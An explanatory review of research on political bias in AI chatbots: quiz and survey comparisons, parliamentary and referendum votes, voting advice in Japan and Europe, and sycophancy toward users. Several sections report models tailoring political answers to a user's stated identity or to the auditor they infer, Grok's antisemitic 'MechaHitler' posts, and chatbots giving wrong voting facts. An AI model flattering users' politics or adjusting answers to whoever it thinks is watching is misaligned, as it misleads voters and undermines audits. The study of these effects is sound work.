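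This measure can mislead because it combines a model's position with how varied its answers are. If the options count as 1 to 4, a second model that always picks the second option would have an average answer of 2, which is closer to the Democrats' average of 1.8 than the first model's average of 1.4. Yet its distance from Democrats would be 0.27, twice the first model's, because Democrats disagree among themselves and this model never varies. Real models can be nearly this uniform. When Santurkar and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

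The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. The nine models' answers matched the American public's views about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change match each other. Even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers on some topics, such as religion.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,540 Pew questions. All six were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but only on 57% to 63% of the questions. Many of those questions hardly divide the parties, and on the 293 that divided them most, the models were closer to Democrats on 75% to 82%. These figures are for questions asked without any mention of the asker's politics, and they changed sharply when the asker claimed to be a conservative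 Republican.

### Votes on real proposals

A model might endorse a left-wing principle in a quiz but reject a left-wing law. Barmettler tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on several national proposals a year. Barmettler first gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models were left of parliament's centre.

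Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 referendum proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, their agreement with the Social Democrats had been four percentage points higher than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, but on the referendums their agreement with Die Mitte was 22 points higher. How far left a model scored on the questionnaire did not predict how often it sided with the left in the referendums.

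Barmettler favors the explanation that models accept progressive principles in the abstract but respond more cautiously to specific bills. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral's model voted no on 40. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties back change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will rarely agree with them, whatever its politics. But a tendency to vote no can't explain the results for the other six models, which voted yes about half the time.

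Some models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorisation couldn't explain the shift to the centre, because the winning side of a referendum doesn't determine which party a model's votes match. That doesn't seem to follow. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, as one would expect in a country run by broad coalitions, then a model that reproduces the results will look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in how often models matched the outcome in referendums held after their release, but the two models for which the paper gives figures had only eight such votes each.

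Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary proposals, and compared their votes with each party's. They removed the proposals' introductions, which often contain persuasive language. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right. In the Netherlands, though, the models agreed with the left mainly on economics. On social and cultural questions, they were much closer to moderate parties than to progressive ones.

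The lean therefore doesn't always disappear when models judge concrete proposals. Chen and colleagues mostly tested small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while Barmettler used the leading models of early 2026. The countries and the kinds of proposal also differed, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. Both tests also forced a choice between yes and no, so a model that tends towards one answer will look close to the parties that give that answer most often.

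### Essays, blog posts and readers' ratings

People often use chatbots to help them write, so the slant of an essay or blog post may matter more than a quiz score. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about [topic]", with 212 political issues, also taken from real conversations. An AI classifier then judged whether each resulting text was for the issue, against it or balanced.

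The eight models the researchers tested, all from 2024, took the same stance in at least half of their texts on more than 70% of the issues. This doesn't by itself show political bias, because a neutral stance also counted. GPT-4o mini had a consistent stance on 180 issues, but it was neutral on 69 of them. The list also included issues such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, where a balanced stance would be inappropriate. The clearest evidence of partisan slant comes from 20 issues on which the researchers could compare the models with American voters. On these, every model was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

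A newer test found less slant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's election that autumn. The texts included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers compared them with the parties' positions and found that most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's differed from the other models' on migration, crime and gender.

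Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how readers perceive the political slant of models' answers, which neither earlier study covers. They showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. Participants compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant, giving 180,126 ratings. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

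*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of 30 questions. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that in Google's. On average, their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one answer that readers judged left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

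Readers from both parties agreed, so Republican suspicion alone doesn't explain the result. But readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one, as Hall acknowledges. They can also miss a slant that comes from leaving something out, although comparing two answers makes this easier to spot. Ratings are therefore a better measure of how much readers trust a model than of how much its slant might influence them.

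Surveys on this scale are expensive, so researchers often use AI models as judges instead. In Khetan and Khetan's *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models played roles in political disputes, and three AI judges scored them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, not significantly different from zero. But the judges also gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5, so part of the measured lean probably comes from the judges. One test answer isn't enough to justify subtracting 15.5 from every model's score.

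Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar error in news classification, where models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. IssueBench is less prone to this error because its AI judge only had to label texts as for or against something. When the researchers compared its labels with human ones, they found that it almost never confused the two.

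### Where the results agree, and what is known about the newest models

Quizzes, survey comparisons, writing tasks and readers' ratings all put most models left of centre on American political questions. These methods have different weaknesses, so the lean is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. Findings differ mainly on the size of the lean, countries other than the United States, and Grok.

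Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the three researchers repeated their study with the major models available by late summer 2025. Readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only one they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites other evaluations that agree, but also one that found Grok to be the only right-leaning model among eight.

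Grok leaned firmly right in the latest American test. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a study by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't simply picking the likely winner.

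Grok has gone through several versions, so the conflicting results may all have been correct when researchers obtained them. The researchers also used different tests, and the same model could argue for a left-wing policy when asked about policy and pick the Republican when asked to choose a candidate. A finding about "Grok" or "ChatGPT" therefore means little unless we know which version researchers tested and how.

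The 97% figure for GPT shows how consistently the model prefers one side in a forced choice, not how strongly. A model with only a slight preference for Democrats in every race would pick them 100% of the time, just as a model with a strong preference would. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, since ChatGPT declined to tell Adam Johnson how to vote in West Virginia. But the result shows that GPT-6.1 Sol favors one party when it has to choose.

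Together with the 16-model quiz from July, this suggests that the left-wing lean of most models persisted into 2026. The Swedish texts suggest that the lean may be small, or at least hard to see, in ordinary writing tasks. A useful next step would be to test the same models on American issues without forcing them to take a side.

A model can have an average score near the centre and still hold extreme views. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and finds that extreme views on different topics can cancel out. Refusals can also make averages misleading. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) found that on abortion, Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone, while GPT sided with whoever was asking. Both could average near the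 middle, so Timoneda counts refusals as a result instead of treating them as missing data.

A left–right score can also miss a model's bias on an important issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes. DeepSeek's model denied that China was violating human rights in Xinjiang, while the other eight affirmed that it was. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used in their questions.

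### Slant compared with what?

Calling a model biased, rather than just different from another model, requires some idea of an unbiased answer. The obvious candidates for that standard are the median voter's view, experts' views, and equal treatment of both sides. The same answer can be biased by one of these standards and unbiased by another.

The median voter is the person with half the electorate on either side. This standard is democratic and fairly easy to measure, but it varies between countries. A defence of tax-funded healthcare is close to the centre in Sweden and well to the left in the United States, so a model that gave the same answer in both could pass in one and fail in the other. This may partly explain why the Swedish study found so little slant. The median voter can also be wrong about facts. Santurkar and colleagues warn that exactly matching public opinion may not be desirable,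 and they offer their measure as a way to examine models, not as a target for developers.

Expert opinion is a better standard for factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. It can't settle whether to abolish the death penalty, because two people can agree on all the evidence about deterrence and still disagree about whether the state should kill. Many political questions involve both facts and values. A model that reports the evidence accurately may look slanted to readers who dispute it, and a model may present a value judgement as if it followed from the evidence.

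Testing whether a model treats parties equally avoids the need to define a political centre. Chen and colleagues asked models to vote on the same proposals with different party names attached. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported proposals less often when they were attributed to right-wing parties. Llama 2 tended to become more supportive when a party was named, and in Spain this happened with every party. Since the text of the proposals stayed the same, GPT-4o mini's behaviour is hard to defend as accuracy or moderation. This is probably the clearest evidence of bias in any of these studies, although it concerns an old model and a rather artificial task. Developers use a related method in their own tests, comparing answers to matched requests from opposite political sides.

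But equal treatment can't be the whole standard, because not all claims deserve it. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* more carefully defines a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally without exaggerating fringe ones. But it's hard to decide what a viewpoint's share of the space should be proportional to. Using public support amounts to the median-voter standard, and using the evidence still requires someone to judge it.

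Many useful comparisons don't need a neutral point. Researchers can find out whether one model is to the left of another, whether a new version has moved, or whether an instruction changes the answers. The most relevant comparison for predicting a chatbot's effect on voters is probably with what they would otherwise have read or watched. A chatbot slightly to the left of the median voter might pull a regular Fox News viewer to the left and a reader of socialist magazines to the right.

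## Where does the slant come from, and how does it affect voting advice?

A left-leaning answer could come from the text a model was trained on, the ratings used to adjust it afterwards, the company's standing instructions, or a web page the chatbot has just retrieved. The cause affects how easy the slant is to change. A company can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but may have to retrain the model to undo the effect of its training text. Companies publish little about how they build their products, so researchers have mostly experimented on small open models or compared finished products.

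### Training text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested whether partisan text makes a model partisan. The researchers further trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each on one of six collections of text: left-wing, centrist and right-wing writing from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. They then gave every copy the Political Compass Test, which produces two scores, each from −10 to 10. Copies of the same model differed only in the added text, so that text must have caused any consistent differences in their scores.

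Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's politics. The largest shift came after training on left-wing Reddit posts, when RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where positive scores are authoritarian. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points on that scale after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 after training on news. Adding more partisan text and training for longer did not push it to the extremes.

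In a similar experiment, researchers trained a later model on speeches from Identity and Democracy, a far-right group in the European Parliament at the time, which moved the model's stances towards the group's (University of Copenhagen, 2024).

These experiments show that text can shift a model's politics, but not that it explains the lean of today's chatbots. To test that, researchers would have to train large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, which is very expensive. Feng and colleagues compared 14 existing models and found that the BERT family was more socially conservative than the GPT family. They suggest this is because BERT learned partly from books, which tend to be less liberal than the web. That may be right, but the families also differ in design, and some of the GPT models had been through post-training.

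### Post-training

The scores that guide post-training often come from a second model, called a reward model. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If the reward model gives higher scores to left-wing statements, the chatbot may learn to produce more of them.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average.

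The slant may not come only from left-leaning people rating the answers, because reward models trained on facts instead of opinions can also lean left. Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models on four collections of true and false answers on subjects such as school science, after removing the few explicitly political examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models still scored left-wing statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

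The reward models trained on facts preferred the left-wing side on labour unions and the right-wing side on taxes and the death penalty. These results don't fit well with the explanation that left-wing statements are more often true, and science questions can't settle any of those disputes. The models more likely learned to associate the style or subject of true statements with one side's politics. Fulay and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with a program that looked only at short runs of words. It could explain the lean for one of the four datasets but not for the others, and the researchers leave the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, which is another possible problem because it might have made the left-wing ones more convincing.

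The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a lean without any political examples in its post-training data. It doesn't show how much of that lean reaches a chatbot, because the researchers didn't use their reward models to train one. Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text leaned further right than post-trained models, and Potter and colleagues also found a difference between the two. Post-training therefore probably causes a good part of the left-wing lean, though these comparisons don't show whether the example answers or the ratings matter more.

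### The developer's country and choices

Differences between companies' models offer another clue to where the slant comes from. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how the writer seemed to view the person, from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a political quiz because it doesn't ask the model for its own opinion.

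Models from different parts of the world favoured different people. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. The same model also tended to be more critical of the West when questioned in Russian than in English.

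American models answering in English also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable than Grok to people associated with equality and environmentalism, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Country and language can't explain these gaps, so they must come from something the companies did differently, such as the training text they chose or the answers they rewarded.

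Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, and their study doesn't show which choice was responsible. They also didn't measure the political views of the people who built the models, so their evidence doesn't fully support their title. A Chinese model may match official views because its developers share them, because the law requires it, or because most Chinese text available for training expresses them.

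### Standing instructions

Standing instructions are the easiest cause of slant to observe, because a company can change them without changing the model. In early July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI instructed Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the instructions also told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025).

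xAI blamed a different set of instructions. In its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, an update on the night of 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. These had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder. The company said that the underlying model was not at fault.

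Grok changed too quickly for retraining to be a likely explanation, which is good evidence that instructions can transform a chatbot's answers. It is much weaker evidence that any particular instruction was responsible, because several changed at about the same time and Musk said Grok had also been too compliant with users trying to manipulate it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that Grok 4's later instructions still included the line about politically incorrect claims, which suggests that this line alone wasn't enough to cause the posts.

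MediaPost also reports that xAI admitted Grok 4 had aligned itself with what Musk "might have said on a topic". The company responded by instructing the model to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An owner's politics can apparently influence a chatbot even without instructions to copy them.

### Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a slant from the pages it reads. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied voting advice in the last week before Japan's lower house election on 8 February 2026. They focused on the ballot in which people vote for one of eleven parties instead of a candidate.

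Each query described an imaginary voter by gender, region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and asked the model to search the web and choose a party. In 24 of the 25 policy conditions, the voter also gave a left-wing or right-wing opinion on their most important issue, which was one of 12, such as whether to protect or amend Japan's pacifist constitution. In the other condition, the voter gave no opinion. Combining the policy conditions with the demographic details made 1,100 profiles.

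The researchers sent these profiles every day for seven days to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched X as well as the web. They also sent them to GPT-4o Mini on five of those days. In total, they sent 36,300 queries across all the models.

Policy opinions moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points on the issues with strong effects, while demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. This gap isn't a sign of bias, since good voting advice should depend on what voters want and not on whether they are men or women. Some policy opinions had little effect. Wanting to abolish the consumption tax on food, for example, raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by at most 6 points in any model.

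The bias lies in which party the models chose for left-wing voters. Averaged over all 12 issues, a left-wing opinion raised the Communist Party's share of recommendations by 29 to 60 points, depending on the model. Yet at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats, shares each left-wing position the Communists hold. For example, seven of the eleven parties clearly favoured a ban on corporate donations to politicians, but when a voter wanted a ban, both versions of Grok recommended the Communists almost every time.

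Policy matching explains the answers on China even less well. In a newspaper's questionnaire, the Communists were neutral on closer ties with China, while the Social Democrats and Nippon Ishin, a party on the right, supported them. GPT-5 Mini was still 60 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communists to a voter who wanted cooperation with China than to one who gave no opinion.

The models didn't favour the left when they weren't told a voter's opinion. Three of the five chose the conservative Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of their answers, and the other two declined to choose more than half the time. Refusals could also vary with a voter's opinions. GPT-5 Mini gave no recommendation to 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, compared with 16% of those with left-wing opinions overall.

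### Is the Communist Party's website to blame?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which pages models can read. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open. Major Japanese newspapers, worried about copyright, tell AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) not to access their sites. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* summarises their explanation that the models read the party's paper and wrongly treat it as independent journalism.

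The sources that the models cited support only part of this. The Communists' website was among the three most-cited sites for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. But Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, so the newspapers' barriers didn't keep them out of its answers. Grok also recommended the Communists to left-wing voters at least as often as GPT-5 Mini did, even though GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites. It is also uncertain whether the sources led to the recommendations, because a model that had already chosen the Communists might cite their website to justify the choice.

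The evidence that models mistake party pages for news is weaker. Miyazaki and Hall asked four models to label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, repeating the test 100 times. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters. Eleven of the addresses were party pages, and only two of the 44 pairings of a model with a party page produced the label "news" more than half the time. Turning on web search didn't change that number. Two exceptions can't explain a pattern that appeared in every model. Miyazaki and Hall also acknowledge that calling *Akahata* news isn't clearly a mistake, because it publishes signed editorials and looks like any other online newspaper.

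The best test is to turn off web search. If models recommended the Communists only because of pages they had just retrieved, the pattern should disappear. Miyazaki and Hall tried this in March 2026 with four of the models they studied, and the pattern remained in all four. It weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but was as strong as before, or slightly stronger, in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

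They then tested four more powerful models, using 100 profiles with search and 100 without. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much a left-wing opinion raised the Communist Party's share of recommendations.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every request when it couldn't search. These runs took place weeks after the election and used small samples, but the effects are too large for either limitation to matter much. Web pages can't be the main cause of the pattern, though they may have strengthened it in two of the older models. Miyazaki and Hall suggest in their appendix that the pattern reflects "a structural feature of these models", which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in their abstract.

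The party's open website could still matter because crawlers also collect training text, so the models may have learned from *Akahata* long before the election. Or perhaps Japanese writers associate the Communists more than any other party with opposing rearmament and defending the constitution, and the models name the most typical left-wing party instead of weighing several that fit. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test the role of search more directly by letting models search the web but removing the party's site from the results.

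Comparing the two versions of Grok comes closest to such a test, because they differed only in whether they also searched X. Searching X changed each party's share by at most 2 points. The small left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi gained the most, although many Americans would expect posts on X to push answers to the right.

### Voting advice in Europe

Chatbots showed a similar concentration before the Dutch election of October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked for the three best-matching parties, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The AP's own *AP warns* (2025) reports that the first choice was the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one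 chatbot, the figure was above 80%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first.

The PVV came first more often than GroenLinks-PvdA (30% against 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025)), so this isn't a lean to the left. The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into left and right and then named one prominent party on each side. The two parties had finished first and second in the previous election, so the models may simply have encountered them more often. Party size can't explain the results in Japan, though, where the Communists weren't the largest party on the left.

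The authority said that the chatbots' makers hadn't biased them deliberately. It blamed the way chatbots work, including training data that nobody can check and web pages that may be wrong or out of date. The chatbots' voting recommendations can't show which of these caused the slant.

A Danish study found slanted advice in models that relied only on what they had learned in training, which suggests that web pages are a less important source of the slant. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire, and asked models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini which party each voter should choose. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that the models disproportionately recommended three parties: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance,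 the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives or Venstre, both established centre-right parties.

The models' own answers to political questions were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats. That lean doesn't explain why they recommended Liberal Alliance so often. The political views a model expresses are therefore a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

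A recommendation can also simply be wrong. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), by the European civil liberties group Liberties, describes a test before Hungary's 2026 election. Researchers prepared five sets of beliefs, each copied from one party's positions, so every question had a correct answer. They gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times, asking first which party to vote for and then for a percentage match with each party. The chatbots often failed to identify the right party. That's a serious failing in a voting aid, even if the errors don't favour any party overall.

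In the Japanese and Dutch results, the models responded to the voter's own views, as they should, but then favoured one party among several that shared them. This slant is neither wholly uniform nor wholly matched to the user. If voters followed this advice, votes could move between left-wing parties without changing the total left-wing vote. In the Netherlands, the advice could also move right-wing voters from moderate parties to the far right, which might widen the distance between left and right.

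All these tests used invented voters, so they show which parties models recommend but not whether real people would vote for them. A real voter may strongly dislike the Communists, already know which party they support, or ask the chatbot to explain its choice and find the reasons weak.

### Errors and partisan sources in the United States

The day before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that American chatbots were also getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Factual errors differ from slant because they needn't help either side. If a chatbot gives everyone the wrong registration deadline, it could stop supporters of both parties from voting. The error would favour one party only if the other party's supporters relied on the chatbot more or were more likely to miss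 the real deadline.

It is less clear how much partisan sources distort chatbots' answers in the United States. One source that could distort them is Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, which launched in October 2025 and is written by Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four AI models to judge both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. AI judges have political leans of their own, but even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

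Language models already cite Grokipedia, and developers may train future models on it. So one company's slant could reach people who use another company's chatbot, first through web search and later through training text.

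## Do chatbots give different political answers to different users?

Chatbots do give different political answers to different users, and the differences range from too small to notice to a complete reversal of position. Some variation is desirable, as in voting advice. Variation is harder to defend when two people get different accounts of what tariffs have done to the economy because they vote differently.

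### Why training on ratings teaches agreement

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and post-training will make the chatbot agree more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.)

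In their idealised account, training doesn't add new answers. It makes the answers a model could already give more or less likely, depending on their scores. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers to a question agree with the user before training, and that the reward model scores each of these higher than the answers that correct the user, always by the same gap g. After training, the share that agrees is:

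p′ = p·e^(βg) / ( p·e^(βg) + 1 − p )

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If p is 0.4 and g is 0.5, agreement rises from 40% to 52% when β is 1, and to 83% when β is 4. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would rise to only 7% when β is 4. Training therefore changes a model's answers most when it was already fairly likely to give either answer, which is probably true of many contested political questions.

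The same training reduces agreement if g is negative. Shapira and colleagues checked the sign of g using public reward models and factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

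This mechanism favours neither the left nor the right. If a rater rewards agreement with both conservative and liberal users, the model learns to agree with each, even when the ratings as a whole are politically balanced.

Raters' preference for agreement may be weaker than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 in ratings from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, and agreement in those cases isn't sycophancy. But on moral and personal questions where the user's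 claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly preferred disagreement.

These results are compatible with the mechanism, because intensive training can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in behaviour. They also suggest that it matters whose ratings a company uses. A company can also train a model to agree with users without any human raters. The Meta researchers had an AI model write marking guidelines for values such as supportiveness, and some of these rewarded answers for validating the user's views. Copies of a small model trained on guidelines for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce one.

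### How a model learns a user's politics

A user can reveal their politics by naming a party, giving an opinion or choosing loaded words, or through something they said weeks ago that the chatbot stored.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items about 450 American policy dilemmas, along with a label describing the user's political type, an opinion in the user's own voice, both, or neither. A label has an effect only if the model infers from it what the user thinks. Some models shifted more with labels and others with opinions, and sensitivity to one didn't reliably predict sensitivity to the other. A model that passes a test with party labels might therefore still shift toward a user's stated opinion. When users gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

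A difference in wording can be enough to change a chatbot's political answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed ones. Reversals were rarer when models wrote freely (9.8% and 1.2%) than when they chose from a list of options. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two did so in at most 0.9%.

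Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this ideological mimicry, because the answers move towards the politics that the wording suggests. They acknowledge that such terms aren't perfect synonyms, so a model may be responding partly to a real difference in meaning. Their test with user biographies avoids this problem by keeping the questions the same. On a five-point scale, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, and by 0.61 and 0.68 in two closed ones. The user's race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, so at least in this test, the models responded much more to users' stated politics than to demographic stereotypes.

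Stored memories work similarly, except that the user may have forgotten them. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a stored belief or trait changes an answer that should be the same for everyone. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models questions about the 2026 midterms and identical search results, varying only a short note about the user. A note that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted the models' citations toward right-leaning sources. The note about distrust also made them cite sources of misinformation or conspiracy theories more often, by 6.3 percentage points.

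The way a system stores memories may increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that reread the earlier conversation, and found more sycophancy with the memory system. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. One plausible reason is that a summary keeps the user's belief and drops the discussion around it.

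Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the position of this information also matters. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about science and maths separated the profile from the question, the increase was only 2.4 points. Somebody else's profile made little difference. Most of the questions weren't about party politics, but the results show that the same stored fact can have a large effect or almost none.

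### What happens when the asker claims to be a Republican?

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether chatbots answer differently when a single sentence identifies the user. They collected 30,990 responses from six models and varied only the asker's stated identity. In the main comparison, they asked the question alone, after "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or after the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

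On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions when the asker gave no identity. When the asker identified as a Republican, this share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model, so all six were closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker identified as a Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. The rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and each party's.

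Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume the asker leans left, so learning that the asker is progressive adds little information. When asked who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. On 30 especially partisan questions, the models also had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear. They picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker's identity wasn't given, 87% when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative. If so, an audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit whoever it assumes the auditor is.

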